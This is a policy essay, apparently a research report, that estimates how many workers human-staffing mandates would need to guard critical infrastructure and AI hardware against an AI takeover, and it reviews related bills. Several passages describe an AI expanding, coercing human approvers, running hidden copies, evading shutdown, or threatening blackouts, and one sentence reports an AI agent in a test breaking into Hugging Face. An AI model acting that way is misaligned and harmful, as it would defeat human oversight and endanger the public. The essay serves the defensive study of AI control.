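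Career posts are not easy to fill either. Noncommissioned officers accounted for about 21,000 of the 50,000 missing troops in 2025. The Korea Times' *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (2026) explains that few conscripts become noncommissioned officers because they would have to apply, pass a selection and initially commit to four years. That is two and a half years more than the 18 months they must serve anyway. The ministry is working on a plan to raise a staff sergeant's pay to around 40 million won ($27,000) a year by 2029, according to The Korea Herald's *Defense chief calls for military overhaul amid demographic cliff, changing warfare*.

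A failed forecast also suggests that births are only part of the cause. In 2023 the Korea Institute for Defense Analysis projected that South Korea's forces would fall to about 450,000 in 2033, but they reached that level in 2025. An unexpected drop in births can't explain the error, because the men who turned 20 in 2025 were already 18 when the institute made the forecast. More likely, fewer people than it expected chose to join or stay as career soldiers.

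Civilian employers don't face these limits. A port can hire women and forty-year-olds and keep them for decades. But a government could recreate some of the army's difficulty by requiring every operator to be a citizen with a security clearance and a site-specific licence.

### Ships without crews

In November 2024 the US Navy's Military Sealift Command, which carries fuel, ammunition and food to the fleet, announced that it would take 17 ships out of service because it had too few civilian mariners. It had about 5,500 mariners for 4,500 posts at sea, according to Professional Mariner's *MSC to sideline 17 ships to ease stress on civilian mariners*, so a typical mariner spent four months aboard for every month at home.

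The 5,500 mariners were about 0.003 percent of US employment. The Command now wants about 9,300, roughly two for each of the 4,500 posts, which is enough for mariners to spend as much time ashore as at sea. About 200,000 Americans held valid mariner credentials in 2023, according to GAO's *Mariner Training* (2026), so the 3,000 or so extra mariners are only 1.5 percent of that group. Many of those people work on ferries or river barges and couldn't step straight into a senior post on an ocean-going ship, but a country of 340 million people still had potential mariners to recruit.

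Pay was one cause of the shortage, partly because federal law restricted it. Under a federal salary limit, the Command's ship masters earned up to 31 percent less than they could have on commercial ships, and its chief engineers up to 26 percent less, according to EIN Presswire's *MSC CIVMAR Pay Update*. The limit also encouraged junior officers to leave before reaching those ranks. Another rule delayed payment of overtime and bonuses above a yearly maximum until the mariner left federal service. Congress raised the salary limit and abolished the yearly maximum in a law signed in December 2025.

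Working conditions were another cause. Mariners spent four months at sea for each month at home, on ships without the internet access that commercial crews had had for years. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Launches Military Sealift Command Workforce Initiative* (2024) adds that the Command had taken on more missions while the whole American merchant fleet was short of crew. These causes reinforced one another, because each mariner who left made it harder for the others to go home on time.

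The shortage has eased since the Navy began to address its causes. By October 2026 the Command had more than 6,200 mariners, and the share leaving each year had fallen from about 15 to 7 percent, its commander said in MarineLink's *MSC's Mariner Math*. At 15 percent, a workforce of 5,500 loses 825 people a year, while at 7 percent, a workforce of 6,200 loses 434. The difference of nearly 400 people a year is enough to explain all of the Command's growth since late 2024, which was about 350 a year. The commander credits the pay reform with an almost instant improvement, but the Navy was also installing internet connections and resting crews, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed. The national population changed far too little in two years to explain the recovery.

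Money has worked slowly, however. Fifteen ships were still out of service in October 2026, and at 350 more mariners a year the Command would need almost nine years to reach 9,300. Training also takes time. One credential for an able seafarer, a skilled deckhand, requires at least 540 days of service on the ocean or the Great Lakes, which takes about 22 months on a schedule of four months at sea and one at home. Officer programmes within a college degree take four years.

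A government can afford high pay when a mandate covers few people. A newly qualified third mate at the Command now earns an average of more than $188,000 in the first year, plus a signing bonus of nearly $58,000. If all 43,700 American power plant operators and dispatchers earned $188,000, their combined pay would rise from about $4.6 billion to $8.2 billion a year, or about $11 more per US resident. Paying the same salary to the 2.6 million workers in the broadest estimate would total about $489 billion a year, or more than $1,400 per resident.

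The Navy could also leave some of its ships in port while it rebuilt its crews. A utility with too few operators can't shut off a city's electricity while it trains more, so it would probably ask the regulator to relax the staffing rule. Even if the shortage was temporary, the relaxed rule could become permanent unless the law funded trained reserves from the start.

### The nursing-home staffing rule

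In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs the main US public health insurance programmes, published minimum staffing levels for nursing homes. Each home would have to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides, and have a registered nurse in the building at all times. For a home with 100 residents, that meant two or three registered nurses, ten or eleven aides and two other nursing staff on every shift, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nursing Homes, HHS on Collision Path Over Staffing Mandate*.

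The rule covered nearly 15,000 nursing homes, so it is a useful comparison for a broad mandate. AHCA/NCAL, the industry's trade association, opposed it. Its *Staffing Mandate Analysis* estimated that homes would have to hire another 102,000 nurses and aides, at a cost of $6.5 billion a year. Those hires would equal about 0.06 percent of US employment, or about seven people per home. By the association's count, only 6 percent of homes already met all four requirements. The health policy research group KFF put the share at 19 percent, but it left out the requirement for a round-the-clock nurse.

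The association blamed a shortage of workers, but its own figures suggest that money was also a problem. In early 2024 nursing homes still had 7 percent fewer workers than before the pandemic, while other parts of the health sector had grown by 5 to 11 percent. Some of the missing staff may have left the workforce, but hospitals and clinics were managing to recruit. The association also complained that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid homes only 86 percent of their costs, which would make it hard for them to raise wages to win people back.

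Location mattered most for the requirement to have a nurse always present. KFF's *In 45 states fewer than half of nursing facilities have enough staff* found that rural homes did slightly better than urban ones on the standards for hours of care, with 20 percent meeting them compared with 18 percent. But the trade association found that 92 percent of rural homes would have to hire more registered nurses to keep one on duty day and night, compared with 80 percent of all homes. The hours of care a home must provide depend on how many residents it has, but keeping one nurse on duty day and night takes about five nurses whether the home has 20 residents or 200. Small substations and village waterworks would have the same difficulty meeting a mandate for constant staffing.

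The regulators had anticipated this and let a home apply for an exemption if the local supply of workers, relative to population, was at least 20 percent below the national average (KFF, *A Closer Look at the Final Nursing Facility Rule*). Opponents still thought the rule was unworkable. In its *Motion for Injunction Pending Appeal* (2025), the State of Kansas accused the government of ignoring nationwide staffing shortages and put the cost of compliance at $43 billion or more.

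In 2025 federal judges in Texas and Iowa struck down the rule's main staffing requirements for a different reason, which was that the agency had exceeded its authority. The Iowa judge found that the agency's general power to make rules did not clearly allow it to impose "rigid staffing requirements", according to the American Hospital Association. Congress could avoid that problem by writing a staffing requirement into a statute, but in July 2025 it barred the agency from enforcing these requirements until the end of September 2034.

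The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services then repealed the minimum staffing standards for nursing homes. Its *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025) cites, among other reasons, the difficulty of recruiting in rural and tribal communities and the risk that homes there would close. It cites a forecast that by 2037 areas outside cities would have 13 percent fewer registered nurses than they needed, compared with 5 percent fewer in cities.

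Nobody enforced the requirements, so we don't know whether homes could have found the 102,000 people. The case is weak evidence that the workers didn't exist. It is better evidence that a plausible but untested claim of shortage can help defeat a broad staffing rule, even one that would need less than 0.1% of the country's workers.

### Whether AI would free up the workers

The main reply to the demographic objection is that an AI capable enough to threaten a takeover could probably do many people's jobs. If companies used it that way, many people would be looking for work, and the state could hire some of them to fill the reserved posts. This reply has some force because a mandate adds little expense until machines can do the reserved work, and by then they can probably do much other work too.

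But AI might learn to run control rooms years before robots can wash an elderly patient or repair a power line. An ageing country would then be short of carers and line workers while the law kept capable people in desk jobs that machines could do. This would be a minor loss if the mandate kept only a few thousand people in those jobs, but if it kept millions, some patients would go without care.

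The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections from August 2026 only partly support this reply. The Bureau expects office and administrative jobs to fall by 752,100 between 2025 and 2035, partly because of AI. That is slightly more than the 703,000 workers needed to keep one person on duty at every American power plant, transmission substation and community water system. But the Bureau also expects the whole economy to add 5.9 million jobs over the same period, which doesn't suggest a great surplus of labour. Many of the office jobs will also disappear because employers don't replace workers who retire, which leaves nobody from those jobs looking for work.

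Indeed Hiring Lab likewise finds that generative AI is changing the tasks within many jobs more than it is eliminating jobs. It estimates that AI could help with almost half of the skills in a typical job, with people still involved. It also reports fewer advertisements for entry-level jobs, which fits the idea that automation is starting to displace people, although the drop could have other causes. All these figures describe AI systems that can't yet run a power station alone. The Bureau also says it adjusts for new technology cautiously, generally waiting for convincing evidence of a long-term change. Its projections would therefore be a poor guide to employment if AI became as capable as the argument for a mandate supposes.

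Even a large surplus of workers might not fill the posts quickly. An accounts clerk who loses her job in Chicago would need a license to operate a reactor, and she may not want to move to a small town beside a power station. Training alone could take years, as it did for the air traffic controllers hired after the 1981 strike. The country also had many more workers than the employers of mariners and rural nurses needed, but too few were both qualified and willing to live where the work was.

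These limits matter much less for posts that people already fill. The 3,400 openings a year for power plant operators and dispatchers come to only 34,000 over a decade. Filling them all with displaced office workers would take one recruit for every 22 office jobs lost, and experienced colleagues would be there to train them. If a government waited until companies had removed the staff from their control rooms, it would have to find trainers as well as recruits.

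Many older people could also fill these posts. Hiring Lab reports that labor force participation among Americans aged 65 to 74 will rise from 27.1 to 29.6 percent by 2034, partly because people are staying healthy for longer. Retired operators would be better suited to approving a few decisions during office hours than to working night shifts or climbing pylons. They would also know how the equipment worked before it was automated.

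### Why ageing makes a mandate harder to defend

Ageing gives employers a reason to automate. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) found that countries whose workforces aged faster also adopted more industrial robots. The paper's explanation is that factories rely on middle-aged people for much of their manual work. As those workers become scarcer, their wages rise, which makes machines a better investment and encourages inventors to develop more of them.

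The finding concerns factory robots, and automating a control room with seven people on duty would save much less in wages than automating a car plant. Even so, the finding suggests that companies in ageing countries will be able to automate reserved posts sooner, because more of the technology will exist, and will have stronger reasons to do so. A mandate would then restrict their main response to the shortage of workers.

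South Korea's government is already making this argument about soldiers. In August 2026 President Lee Jae Myung said that the low birth rate made it both impossible and undesirable to keep a military that relied heavily on personnel (Gökce, 2026, *South Korean president calls for 'smart' military amid low birth rate*). The month before, the navy had tested a humanoid robot as a ship's helmsman. According to The Korea Herald, the defence ministry is considering cutting the number of troops who guard the border line with North Korea to about 6,000 and using AI to monitor it. It would keep more than 16,000 troops further back, ready to respond. A human-operation mandate would have to protect watch posts like the ones on this border.

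The ministry still wants about 500,000 defence personnel in 2040, including reservists and civilians as well as active-duty troops. Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, said that "even advanced science and technology are ultimately handled by people". His plan included about 50,000 noncommissioned officers who would specialise in advanced weapons and serve longer. That is consistent with keeping a small number of skilled people in charge of the machines, but it would do little to keep a person at every post.

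South Korea has also repealed a minimum headcount in response to population decline. Until 2023, the law required its military to keep 500,000 full-time troops. The government dropped the requirement even though its own defence ministry put North Korea's army at about 1.2 million. A minimum that protected people from an AI takeover would probably be harder to defend politically, because voters can't see the threat and would still see nothing if the mandate worked, while the companies that had to employ the operators would see the cost in their accounts every year.

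Companies could therefore defeat a mandate in an ageing country even if it needed very few workers. They would only have to persuade legislators that it kept people from more useful jobs, much as the nursing-home owners argued successfully that minimum staffing would close homes. Companies would have a weaker argument, at least at first, against a law that covers existing jobs, as the rule on nuclear control-room crews did.

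Workers who had lost their jobs to AI, however, might support a law reserving work for people, because it would offer some of them a job and others the hope of one. Their support would be strongest where unemployment was high. In a country where employers were still short of staff, there would be fewer such voters, and a minister who wanted to keep people in control rooms would have to defend the policy mainly as protection against AI.

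## Five designs of mandate and the workforce each would need

A human-operation mandate that puts somebody on duty at every substation could need hundreds of times as many workers as one that requires three people to approve every new AI data centre. The table compares five designs for the United States, which had 170.3 million jobs in 2025. The last column gives how many times the number of sites could double before the mandate needed every worker in the country.

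| Design | Basis of the count | Workers | Share of US employment | Share if the workforce were 20% smaller | Doublings before it needed everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Human consent to a few listed actions | 100 sites × 3 posts × 5 (assumed) | 1,500 | 0.0009% | 0.0011% | 16.8 |
| B. Qualified staff in existing control rooms (power sector only) | Official job count | 43,700 | 0.026% | 0.032% | 11.9 |
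| C. Crews at sites that make, house and power AI hardware | 500 sites × 10 posts × 5 (assumed) | 25,000 | 0.015% | 0.018% | 12.7 |
| D. A minimum crew at every critical facility | 140,676 counted sites and 5,000 assumed ones | 1.2 to 2.6 million | 0.7–1.5% | 0.9–1.9% | 7.1 to 6.0 |
| E. A part-time reserve trained in manual operation | 300,000 people × 10 days a year | 13,700 full-time equivalents | 0.008% (0.18% enrolled) | 0.010% (0.22% enrolled) | 9.1, counting everyone enrolled |

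Only the estimate for design B comes entirely from an official count, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for power plant operators, distributors and dispatchers. The estimate for design D combines official counts of power plants, transmission substations and community water systems with an assumed 5,000 ports, refineries, fuel depots and rail yards. Its lower figure is based on one person on duty at each counted site, and its higher figure on three.

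The numbers of sites and posts in A and C are assumptions, and the totals change in proportion. If C covered 1,000 sites, it would need 50,000 people. The 300,000 people in E come from the estimate of how many it would take to run American substations by hand, as Ukrainian engineers ran theirs after the 2015 attack. The ten days of training are also an assumption, and at eight hours a day they equal the working hours of about 13,700 full-time employees (300,000 × 80 ÷ 1,752).

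### Fewer workers or more sites

If the workforce shrank by a fifth, every share would rise by a quarter (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The increase would be noticeable for D, but the full-time staff in each of the other designs would still be less than 0.04 percent of employment. At 0.7 percent a year, the rate of decline forecast for South Korea's population, a workforce would take about 32 years to shrink by a fifth and about a century to halve.

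Doubling the number of sites has the same effect on a mandate's share as halving the workforce, and some researchers think machines could double an economy's output in about a year. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the organisation calls a rough note, describes factories where robots build more robots and more factories. At first people would do the physical work under AI direction, and output might rise about tenfold, partly because people who had lost desk jobs would move into manual ones. Robots would then replace the people, and the number of robots would start to double.

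Forethought estimates the speed in two ways. American manufacturers produce about half as much value in a year as their buildings and machines are worth, so equipment that made only more equipment could double in about two years. AI management might cut that to a year or less. The second estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. If it worked day and night at twice the average worker's productivity, it would do $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. New factories take longer than that to build, which raises the estimate to one to two years, but cheaper AI labour lowers it to about one.

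Binder (2026), who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar answer by a different method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Using US government records of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, Binder calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year if it reinvested nearly everything. If half the output went to people's needs, doubling would take 20 months.

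If the number of sites doubled yearly too, the lower version of D would need every American worker in about seven years and the higher version in six. At 20 percent growth a year, they would reach that point in about 27 and 23 years. The starting figure has little effect on these times. If D covered only 50,000 facilities with four posts each, it would need a million people, or 0.59 percent of employment, rising to 0.73 percent if the workforce were a fifth smaller. At 0.59 percent, it would need every worker after 7.4 years of yearly doubling, or 28 years at 20 percent growth.

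D would become unaffordable much sooner than that. After three doublings, even the lower version would need 5.7 percent of today's employment.

### Why the sites may multiply more slowly

There are good reasons to doubt that the number of sites would double every year. Forethought gives one year for a doubling of robots in its main text, but concludes in its appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The number of robots most recently took six years to double. At that rate, the lower version of D would last about 43 years.

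Both estimates also assume that machines can already do all the physical work. If Lee is right about the limits of robots, that could be decades away. Binder expects a slower start even with the necessary AI available, because the world has so few robots and machine tools. In his model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If the number of critical facilities grew at the same pace, the lower version of D would grow in six years from 1.2 million workers to 4.8 million, or 2.8 percent of today's employment.

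Forethought counts robots and Binder counts output, and either can grow without new sites if companies enlarge the plants they already have. If output doubled every year while the average plant grew by half, the number of plants would rise by only a third a year (2 ÷ 1.5). At that rate, the lower version of D would last about 17 years.

The mandate would also slow growth, since plants could open only as fast as employers found crews for them. D would never absorb the whole workforce, because industry would stop expanding or legislators would repeal the law first.

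Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks would not stop an industrial boom. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, because people could move over from the other 19. He expects that companies would probably have automated the last tasks by then. A mandate would prevent that, because the law would require people to do those tasks. The first years of the boom might also be a bad time to recruit, because he expects investors to compete for construction workers and thinks factories might employ more people.

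His strongest argument against a mandate is that the factories could go elsewhere. If one American state kept the robots out, another would take them, and a country that refused them would fall behind one that didn't. Someone worried about AI takeover might welcome a law that limited how fast industry could grow, but the limit would have to apply in many countries.

### A: consent to a few listed actions

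Under design A, three people would have to approve certain steps before they could go ahead. These might include switching on a new AI data centre, releasing a batch of AI chips from a factory or starting a large private power station. If the approvals could wait for office hours, the 100 sites would need about 360 people (100 × 3 × 1.2) instead of 1,500.

This design mainly protects against an AI expanding. It is cheap enough to use several approvers from different employers, which makes them much harder to persuade or coerce. It does nothing about an AI running on hardware that people have already approved. Companies could also avoid the list, perhaps by splitting a large data centre into smaller ones below the legal threshold or by building in another country.

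Growth would strain A by increasing the approvers' workload before headcount became a problem. Suppose the approvers at one site receive ten requests in a 40-hour week, which gives them four hours for each. If requests doubled every year and nobody hired more approvers, after five years they would have seven and a half minutes for each, too little to check much before giving the three signatures the law would still require.

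A government could avoid this by hiring in proportion to the work. Even after five doublings, A would need only 48,000 people, or 0.03 percent of employment, so ageing is almost no reason to reject it. The remaining difficulty is finding approvers who know enough about chips or data centres to recognise a dangerous request, and who would turn down better-paid jobs in the industry they check.

### B: qualified staff in existing control rooms

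Design B would keep people in the jobs that already run the power system. It would mainly benefit the public, because an AI without control of the grid would find it harder to threaten a city with a blackout. It would also retain workers who understand the grid well enough to notice when something is wrong.

The 43,700 figure covers only the power sector. Adding the 126,750 water and wastewater operators would bring the total to about 170,000, or 0.1 percent of employment. Nearly all of these people already work in these jobs, so the law would create few new ones at first.

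Under design B, an AI could still use generators that the operators in those control rooms do not control. The law would also have to give operators physical controls that the software could not override, which control-room staff in Ukraine lacked in 2015.

A growing power system would not necessarily need many more dispatchers, since seven people on duty can direct the grid for the whole of New York State. But each new power station might need its own crew of plant operators. In Binder's model, electricity output quadruples after six years. If the number of stations also quadrupled and the number of dispatchers stayed the same, B would need about 149,000 people in the power sector (35,000 × 4 + 8,600), which is still less than 0.1 percent of employment.

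The demographic objection to B therefore fails at the national level, but a small town could still struggle to replace its reactor operators when they retired. The political version of the objection also still applies, since employers could argue that other industries needed the operators more.

### C: crews at the sites that make, house and power AI hardware

Design C would put ten people on duty at each of 500 chip plants, data centres and power stations that AI depends on. Each site would employ about 50 people to cover those posts. Some would look after power and cooling, some would release finished chips, and some would control manual breakers that could cut off the computers.

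These crews would have direct control over an AI's physical support, which the grid dispatchers in B might not have. They could also stop a data centre used only for training without cutting power to anyone's home. But C would cover only hardware in the country that passed the law, which would leave out chip plants in Taiwan. Copies of an AI might also run on ordinary computers that regulators overlooked.

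Private generators are another possible gap. Putting one person on duty at each of the 1,888 generators in the US commercial sector would take 9,440 workers, raising the total for design C to about 34,400. This probably overstates the need, because several generators may share a site and most have nothing to do with AI.

A 2026 proposal would use the electricity supply as a safety control. A very large data centre would get its grid connection only after its owner had disclosed what it would run and who would use it. Outside auditors would check this information and test the shutdown equipment. In an emergency, the government could use rules it had set in advance to order the utility to cut the supply. A separate safety authority, rather than the utility, would judge whether an AI model was dangerous.

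Utilities already have some comparable powers. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, can make blockchain computing customers reduce their demand to 5 percent of their recent peak for up to 300 hours a year, with two hours' notice. During the Texas emergency of February 2021, the grid operator ordered cuts that reached about 10,500 megawatts. Both examples show that a utility can cut supply to large users or whole areas at short notice, though neither power has anything to do with AI safety.

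This proposal would need few people. If each of 500 data centres kept one extra person on duty who could disconnect it by hand, that would take 2,500 workers. Most of the other work would go to auditors and existing utility staff.

The proposal works best before a data centre opens, when refusing a grid connection can't interrupt anyone's medical records or bank payments. Once the site is running, its owner may have private turbines, batteries or copies of the AI elsewhere. Energy is also less concentrated than chip production, which gives an AI more ways around the rule. The government would need to regulate backup generators as well as grid connections, and find out in advance which essential services each data centre supports.

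Politicians have become more willing to regulate data centres, though not to guard against AI takeover. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed seven data-centre laws (CalMatters, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*, 2026). Three make operators bear more of the cost of electrical infrastructure, three require them to disclose their use of water and other resources, and one ends their eligibility for exemptions from environmental review. None of the seven regulates who operates the buildings.

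Public opposition to data centres might help C pass. According to CalMatters, a Gallup poll in May found that seven in ten Americans oppose data-centre construction in their communities. But that opposition is mostly about bills, water and land, and a company could address it by building an unstaffed data centre in a desert. The industry also warns that more regulation could drive it out of California, so a state law might push the sites C is meant to cover elsewhere.

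Ageing alone would cause C little difficulty. Finding 25,000 people nationwide is easy, although finding 50 near a remote data centre might not be. Growth matters more, because AI sites are likely to multiply before other kinds of facility do. If C's workforce had to double every year for five years, it would reach 800,000, or about 0.5 percent of employment. A law could limit the increase by tying staffing to the number of separate sites, which would encourage companies to build fewer, larger ones.

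### D: a minimum crew at every critical facility

Design D would close many of the gaps in the narrower designs. An AI could not avoid the law by switching to a small power station, as it could if the law covered only large ones. If it needed most of an industry to keep growing, it would have to win over people at thousands of places.

But D is weaker if an AI needs only one site, because more sites would give it more people to try, many of them on duty alone. D would also do little about facilities abroad and could miss new kinds of site that legislators had not listed.

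The demographic objection is strongest here. A country with a shrinking workforce would have to recruit over a million people, many for remote places, while its care homes were also looking for staff. The lower version of D needs about 12 times the 102,000 people that American nursing homes said they would have to hire under the 2024 staffing rule.

One easy way to reduce the workforce would be to have workers visit transmission substations once a week instead of staying there day and night. The lower version would then need 818,000 people instead of about 1.2 million. That is still a large workforce, at 0.48 percent of employment, and weekly visits would give less protection against an AI because each substation would be unstaffed for most of the week.

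In a workforce a fifth smaller, the higher version would require 1.9 percent of employment. Even that is not strictly impossible, since South Korea keeps a similar share of its workforce in uniform, though it relies on conscription. But rapid growth would make this very expensive law impossible.

### E: a part-time reserve that can run things by hand

Members of a part-time reserve would keep their ordinary jobs and train in manual operation for ten days a year. If the government paid them the median wage for water operators, about $224 a day, wages would total roughly $670 million a year, or $2 per US resident. Instructors and equipment would cost extra.

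The reserve would let crews restore essential services sooner, which would make operators more willing to switch an AI off and would weaken an AI's threat to cause a blackout.

Design E creates no human chokepoint by itself, because an AI could expand for years while the reserve practised, until somebody decided to stop it. The reserve would also be useless at plants whose owners had removed the manual controls, and ten days a year may be too little practice for judging a confusing fault.

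Unlike the workforce in D, the reserve need not grow with the number of factories. It exists to keep essential services running for people, and an ageing country's population is unlikely to double. If the United States built ten times as many data centres, the reserve could leave the new ones switched off. The table's 9.1 doublings would therefore apply only if the government chose to have the reserve run them too.

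The shortage of workers would matter most during a call-up. If all 300,000 reservists reported for duty, 0.18 percent of the workforce would leave their normal jobs, possibly for months. The government could limit the damage by recruiting retired operators and office staff instead of nurses or line workers already in short supply. If reservists served ten-year terms, the government would need 30,000 recruits a year.

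A government could combine this reserve with the first three designs. A, B, C and E together would need about 83,900 full-time equivalents, or 0.05 percent of employment, and the 43,700 people in B already have their jobs. The combination would need far fewer workers than D and would cover an AI's expansion, its hardware and the services people depend on, but it would leave out most small facilities and everything abroad.

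### What existing laws and bills require

Few lawmakers have proposed anything as demanding as these designs. The table groups texts by whether they require staff, human consent, or only a technical capability to oversee or stop a system.

| Text | Main requirement | Nearest design | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 833 | Consent, plus at least one trained employee per agency | A | In an Assembly committee that declined to advance it on 13 August |
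| California SB 1011 | Consent and enough staff to review AI decisions | B | On the Senate's inactive file since 28 May |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Capability to oversee and stop, plus competent staff with no fixed number | B, without a minimum | In force, but these duties start in December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Capability to slow or stop an AI system | None | In a House committee |

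SB 833, a California bill on AI in critical infrastructure, would require a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve any action it proposed before the system carried it out (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 833*, 2025). Each state agency using such a system would designate at least one employee to run the oversight, but if the system ran day and night, the monitoring alone would take about five people.

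The bill has an exception that could remove most of the consent requirement. If the oversight staff decided that prior approval was "substantially disruptive", the agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead. The March 2025 text, which LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB833* (2025) reproduces, limited the exception to existing systems that an immediate pause would destabilise. In the July version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described, it could apply to any system the bill covered. As AI made decisions faster, waiting for a person would become more disruptive, so the exception would apply more often just as consent became more important.

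SB 833 passed the state Senate 37 to 0. Industry groups opposed it, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought their main concern was a separate requirement to report incidents, which the bill's author agreed to remove. The committee recorded no complaint that agencies lacked the staff. The bill stayed in the Assembly for another year, and the Assembly's appropriations committee held it on 13 August 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026).

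The same senator, Jerry McNerney, also introduced SB 1011, which covers electricity and gas utilities. Its amended text comes closer to B because it contains a staffing rule. The version reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) would require utilities to keep enough people to support "meaningful human review and approval processes", and the state's utility regulator would decide how many are enough. The bill would also require human approval for AI uses that are high-risk, safety-sensitive or likely to have a material effect on operations.

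The flexible number would help a utility adapt to different systems, but the regulator might allow smaller crews as the AI improved. Amendments in May also removed an earlier draft's guarantee that reviewers could reject or delay an AI's use without being penalized, along with its ban on workloads and performance targets that made refusal impractical. Such protections matter for any human chokepoint, because without them a utility could employ plenty of reviewers who felt unable to say no.

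Unions sponsored SB 1011, and businesses and several utilities opposed it. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1011* (2026) records arguments about the regulator's expertise, a definition of AI that might include decades-old control systems, and unnecessary paperwork for public utilities, but none about a shortage of workers. This suggests that utilities did not see the bill's staffing rule as impossible, but it is weak evidence about a stronger mandate, because the bill did not specify a number of staff.

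McNerney had the bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026), and California's legislative session ended on 31 August (Mondaq, *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Both bills are therefore almost certainly dead, and supporters would have to introduce new ones.

The EU AI Act is already law, but it requires less than SB 1011 in one respect. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, ignore or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include safety components used to manage road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

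Neither article sets a minimum number of staff or generally requires human approval before the system acts. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for some police and border work. A similar rule for opening AI data centres would be a version of design A. For critical infrastructure, one trained person overseeing many sites might satisfy the Act, in which case the demographic objection would hardly apply.

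The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is more clearly about capability. Introduced on 23 July, it would require certain companies to "maintain a technical capability" to shut down their technology. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or stop its system, and a company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

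Reasons for an order include an AI evading shutdown, at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. It might therefore not have covered the incident that brought it publicity, when an AI agent in an internal OpenAI test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, partly using a model that OpenAI had not released. At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee.

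California may also propose a capability rule. In September 2026 Newsom asked two state agencies to recommend by 16 November how the law could require a kill switch, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He had vetoed a bill with such a requirement in 2024.

A kill switch lets the AI keep running until someone orders it to stop, so it is not a human chokepoint. It would become one if the AI's permission to run expired every day unless two people renewed it. If ten companies each kept two people on duty day and night to do this, they would need 100 workers in total, assuming five workers to fill each round-the-clock post (10 × 2 × 5).
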